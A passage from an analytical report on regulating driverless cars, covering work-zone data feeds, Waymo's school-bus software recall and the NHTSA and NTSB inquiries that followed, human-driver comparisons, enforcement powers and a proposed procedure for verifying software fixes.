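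The information often comes first from a contractor or highway employee who books a closure days ahead. In California, the state transport department's lane closure system also records when the crew reports putting down its first cone and picking up its last. The crew usually has to make these reports while managing a dangerous worksite at night. Some newer arrow boards, the illuminated signs that direct traffic out of a lane, transmit their position and status automatically. This is more reliable, but a board's position shows only where the closure starts, and the cones may extend for a mile beyond it.

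WZDx has fields for whether anyone has verified a closure's start time and position. This matters more than how often the feed refreshes, because a server may publish a new copy every minute and still repeat what a contractor entered days earlier. If a closure is scheduled for 9 pm but the crew sets out its cones at 8.40, any car that relies on the schedule will treat the closed lane as open for 20 minutes.

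Position can be just as vague. If a closure's start is known only to the nearest tenth of a mile (160 metres), a car at 65 mph takes about five and a half seconds to cover that distance. Coordinates with six decimal places look more precise but may come from a point that someone clicked on a screen.

A manufacturer can allow for these errors by letting a feed make the car more cautious but never less. If the feed shows a closure that the car doesn't detect, the car can slow down or take another route, which delays the passenger by a few minutes. If the car detects cones where the feed shows an open lane, it should follow the cones.

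### Whether better data would have kept the cars out

The Phoenix entries would have been the easiest for a feed to prevent. The closures were planned, and a router that treats a closed ramp as unavailable never sends a car to it, whether or not the software can read the signs. This still depends on somebody having entered the right ramp and hours in the feed.

If Waymo had kept its cars off that stretch of freeway on 18 May, none would have driven between the cones. Relying on data alone would have been less reliable, because a car using the open lanes would still have had to stay in them. If its software ranked avoiding another hazard above staying out of the construction zone, data on the zone's exact position might not have changed the decision.

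The 6 November update was probably an attempt to avoid known closures, judging by the phrase about reducing exposure. Three cars entered a closure three days later. Either Waymo's records omitted the closure or gave the wrong time or place for it, or the cars had the correct information and went in anyway. Better feeds would fix only missing or inaccurate records. Comparing the road authority's entry for that night with the data in the three cars would show which explanation is right. The authority would need to have kept old copies of its feed, because a live feed normally drops a closure once it ends.

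When several cars enter the same closure, an alert after the first could protect the rest. The first car may be unable to send one, because its software cannot report a closure it has not recognised, but a road worker or police officer would have noticed the car. The officer could use California's geofencing law to keep other cars away, but road crews do not clearly fall within the law's list of emergency officials. Giving road crews the same power, or a number to call, might prevent more repeat entries than a new radio message would.

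Police may start a traffic break within minutes of seeing debris on the road, so no work-zone feed could have warned the robotaxi that tried to pass one. A patrol car with a V2X radio could broadcast its position and signal that its lights were flashing, but the software would still have to determine that the robotaxi should stay behind the patrol car.

Radio might have helped more in the hand-signal collision. J2735 also has a Personal Safety Message, which a pedestrian, cyclist or road worker can send from a portable device. It includes a code for a person directing traffic. If the officer had carried such a device and the car had been able to receive the message, the car would have had evidence that the officer was still behind the obstruction. The message has no code for the officer's hand signals, so the car would have had to store the last signal and wait.

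## Ordering a software fix and checking that it worked

Once an investigator has evidence that a software release drives badly, someone has to get the company to change it and then check whether the change worked. In the United States, this is usually done through a recall. Recalls are a good way to get new software onto cars, but a much less reliable way to find out whether the cars then behave differently.

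### From detection to recall query

A recall starts when someone notices a problem. The manufacturer may find it in its own fleet data, or NHTSA may find it in crash reports, complaints or the news. NHTSA can then open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and demand information from the company. If questions remain, it can move on to a more detailed engineering analysis.

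A manufacturer that determines its product has a safety defect must recall it. NHTSA can also order a recall after deciding for itself that there is a defect and hearing the company's response, but companies usually file a recall first. They often call these recalls voluntary, although the law requires a company to file once it knows of a safety defect.

The manufacturer has five working days to file the report required by Part 573 of the federal regulations. The report identifies the product, the number of units, the defect, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. A company may file before it has a final remedy, as Waymo did in its report about flooded roads. NHTSA then asked Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

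The repair must be free. For privately owned cars, the manufacturer normally writes to the owners within 60 days and tells NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. If NHTSA later doubts the remedy or thinks the recall missed some vehicles, it can open a recall query. This is a set of questions, not a finding, but it can lead to a new or wider recall.

NHTSA and manufacturers measure a recall's completion by the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. That works well for a faulty air bag inflator, because engineers can test the replacement on a bench and expect others of the same design to work too. With driving software, 100% completion means every car has the new release, but the cars may still drive past school buses if the engineers misunderstood the fault or fixed only one of several.

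### Recall 25E084

Waymo's ADS has a feature that keeps it from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that this feature caused no trouble around school buses until the driverless release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

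Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this through field monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car left a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. Waymo's report gives no city, so the two descriptions may be of the same event. A news report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because the fleet drove so many miles a week.

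Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The same release included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so any later improvement would be hard to attribute to the hotfix alone.

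Waymo had not yet announced a recall when the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company on 24 November to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided to file one eight days later, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall report is dated 10 December, six working days after the decision, though NHTSA may have first received it on a different date.

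The recall covered 3,067 systems, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed. The company knew of no collisions linked to the behaviour, but it knew of 12 citations, the last on 14 November.

### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had evidence that did not come from Waymo, because its buses have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. A contractor, BusPatrol, filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether it shows an offence, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If it does, the vehicle's registered owner gets a citation in the post.

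By 20 November 2025, Austin ISD had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. The district complained in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of them came after the company wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

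Waymo began installing the hotfix on 5 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. Anyone with the district's videos and Waymo's installation log could find out. After 17 November, however, every car should have had the fix.

The violations continued. Austin had documented 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and other reports give 24 or 25. On 19 December, for example, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus. Allowing for school holidays, Austin's rate seems to have fallen from 1.5 violations a week to one or less, so the fix may well have helped.

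Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The cause Waymo gave in its recall report cannot explain any that happened before the August release reached the cars. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman also points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, which does not fit a fault that makes cars set off again after yielding.

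Texas bars local governments from regulating autonomous vehicles, so Austin's school district asked Waymo to voluntarily stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain (ODD) until it had a working fix, for instance by avoiding scheduled bus stops when children use them. Waymo imposed similar restrictions after the April 2026 flood and reported them to NHTSA.

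### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its earlier evaluation, PE25013, with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It said it opened the query because "a majority" of the incidents it identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

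"A majority" is hard to interpret without knowing when NHTSA stopped counting incidents. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. If NHTSA counted up to the day it opened the query, the count also included roughly 35 school weeks after the fix. About 80% of the incidents would then have come after the fix if it had changed nothing and the fleet had stayed the same size. If the true share was 51%, the weekly rate of incidents fell by almost three-quarters.

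But NHTSA's written request to Waymo covered incidents only up to 3 December 2025. If NHTSA's count relied mainly on Waymo's answer, a majority of incidents after 17 November would mean the problem had become much worse. NHTSA probably also counted incidents after 3 December, given the violations reported in January, but it has not published the dates its count covers.

Waymo responded to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is usually cited only if a bus camera records it or a police officer sees it. The claim would be much more informative if it included the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered in those months.

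### The NTSB investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a fix, is examining the Austin incidents separately. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident.

At 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car met a school bus coming the other way on a street without a median. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car stopped for it. The car then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

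The hotfix addressed a different fault. The car had stopped correctly, and its question to the agent suggests that the software had at least identified a school bus as a possibility. Replaying the drive with the agent's answer corrected might produce a perfect result, but the same failure could still happen again the next morning. NHTSA allowed for such causes in PE25013 by defining the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation.

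The NTSB's investigation was still open in November 2026. It has not yet determined a probable cause or issued safety recommendations.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its chief safety officer repeated the claim in January and said that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The company has also pointed out that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That record is relevant, but it includes very little driving past stopped school buses.

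Human drivers set a low standard, since US school transport officials estimate that they illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. In the January incident the NTSB described, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped.

Critics have compared violations per vehicle. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* calculates that one in four Waymo cars in Austin had illegally passed a school bus, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a rate about 65 times higher. Koopman uses a larger estimate of Waymo's fleet, 200 cars instead of just over 100, and puts the figures at 12% for Waymo and about 1% for human drivers.

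Both comparisons exaggerate the difference because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. If a robotaxi meets five times as many school buses, the ratio of 65 falls to 13, and Koopman's ratio of 12 falls to 2.4. Most of the Waymo violations in these counts also happened before the company finished installing the fix, so they are weak evidence against a claim about the updated software.

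The fair way to compare Waymo with human drivers is by illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo has not published its rate. Bus cameras could supply both rates if the contractor counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that did not.

Even a favourable result would not settle how safe a robotaxi should be. Koopman argues that it should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in the same situation, which is close to the test in British law. A careful driver stops for a school bus, so it is not enough to beat an average that includes millions of offenders. I find that persuasive for a rule this clear, where a driver who is unsure can wait.

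### Other powers over a faulty version

Ordinary traffic penalties put little pressure on a robotaxi company. At $300 each, 25 Austin tickets would cost $7,500. California's notices of noncompliance carry no fine, but repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to the suspension or revocation of a permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The DMV used a permit restriction to take Waymo off freeways in November 2026. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

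A type-approval authority can refuse to extend an approval to a new software version. It can also withdraw an approval if the manufacturer's vehicles do not conform to the approved type, which stops the manufacturer from selling more of them under that approval. Cars already on the road require separate action, such as a recall. In the EU, authorities can act against a vehicle that presents a serious risk even if it conforms to its approval. The European Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle for breaking the rules.

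Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a wider range of sanctions. The government will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. It will also be able to fine the company, order it to take particular steps (a compliance notice), or order it to make up for harm it has caused (a redress notice). Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a criminal offence. These powers will have little practical use until the authorisation scheme is running.

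| Power | One software version | One road type | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA recall | Yes; 25E084 covered releases by date | Through the remedy, as with flooded roads | Yes, if every vehicle has the defect |
| California notice of noncompliance | No; it concerns one incident | No | Only by leading to action on the permit |
| California permit action | Possibly, as a permit condition | Yes, as with freeways | Yes, within the state |
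| Type-approval authority | Yes, by refusing an extension | Possibly, by narrowing the approved ODD | Withdrawal stops new sales; cars in use need a further order |
| British sanctions | Possibly, through a compliance notice | Yes, by varying the authorisation | Yes, by suspending or withdrawing it |

NHTSA is the only US regulator in the table that can act nationwide, but it has no operating permit to suspend while a company works on a fix. For now, the states can get cars off a particular kind of road most quickly.

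### Whether Congress would limit the states

Federal law bars a state from setting a vehicle safety standard that differs from a federal standard covering the same aspect of performance. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so states have had room to regulate it. A pending House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would bar states from regulating the design, construction or performance of an ADS, but would let them keep their traffic laws and vehicle registration.

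If Congress passed a law along these lines, a citation for passing a school bus would probably survive, but a permit condition banning a named release probably would not, because it regulates the software's performance. California's freeway restriction is harder to classify because it limits where cars may drive based on how they perform there. The outcome would depend on the final wording and the courts.

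The industry has wanted a national framework for years. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which more than 93% of the industry's chief executives called it the most important step towards safe deployment. Companies reasonably argue that 50 states should not each set their own technical requirements for the same software. But if Congress removes the states' power to restrict a faulty version, it should give NHTSA the power to do so just as quickly.

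### A procedure for accepting a fix

Regulators could ask for five things before treating a software recall as complete:

1. The company names the faulty release, the fixed release and any changes outside the car.
2. It reproduces the failure on the faulty release.
3. It shows that the fixed release passes the same cases and a varied set of new ones.
4. It installs the fix in stages, with rules agreed in advance for stopping.
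5. It reports encounters as well as failures for each release, for long enough to show whether the behaviour has changed.

Reproducing the failure matters because a test that the faulty release also passes is no evidence of a fix. In the school-bus case, Waymo could replay its recordings of the violations on three releases: the one before 20 August, the August release and the hotfix. If Waymo's explanation is right, only the August release should drive past the bus. If the earlier release also does so in any recording, that would point to another cause. For the January incident, Waymo would need to test its remote staff too, for example by showing them the same images mixed with others and counting the wrong answers.

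The new cases should differ from the known failures. They could include buses approached from behind, head-on and from a side street, in daylight and darkness, with different light patterns and other drivers passing illegally. Regression tests should cover the feature the hotfix changed. A car that now stays stopped for a school bus should still make way for an ambulance when it can do so safely.

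Waymo tested its cars with Austin's buses only after it had installed the fix. In early December the district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district's representative said two or three more violations followed. Four hours in a car park is useful for recording light patterns, but too short to show that a rare failure has been fixed.

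Staged release is harder for an urgent fix than for a routine update, because stopping the rollout leaves the remaining cars with software known to be faulty. The stopping rule therefore has to cover how those cars will operate in the meantime. For example, a company might put the fix on a tenth of its cars and agree to stop the rollout if any of them passes a school bus illegally. If one does, the whole fleet could keep away from bus stops at school times until engineers have found the cause.

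NHTSA already has the power to demand most of this information. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of every incident, the software's planned paths and its predictions about other road users. It also requested the ADS version in each incident, in enough detail to distinguish software and hardware updates, and the versions before and after every relevant change. A company that fails to answer could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

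NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered, but not how many it had encountered on each software release. A vehicle that encountered 200 buses between June and December may have run several releases in that time, so NHTSA cannot tell from the total whether the hotfix reduced the failure rate. Waymo should be able to split the figure by date using its installation records.

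| Step | Public evidence in the school-bus case | Missing from public view |
|---|---|---|
| Name the versions | Release dates of the faulty software and the hotfix | The release in each later incident; changes to remote assistance |
| Reproduce the failure | Waymo's written explanation of the cause | Replays on the old, faulty and fixed releases |
| Pass varied tests | Waymo's statement that validation succeeded; the session with Austin's buses | Test cases, pass criteria and results |
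| Release in stages | Installation from 5 to 17 November 2025 | Size of each stage; any stopping rules |
| Report encounters and failures | School districts' counts; Waymo's "thousands" of encounters a week | Encounters and illegal passes for each release |

Some of the missing material, such as video of children, should stay private. The last row needs only a few totals, and NHTSA could ask Waymo for permission to publish them when the agency closes RQ26006. The totals should cover at least one full school term and include the releases after the hotfix, since one of those could have brought the fault back.
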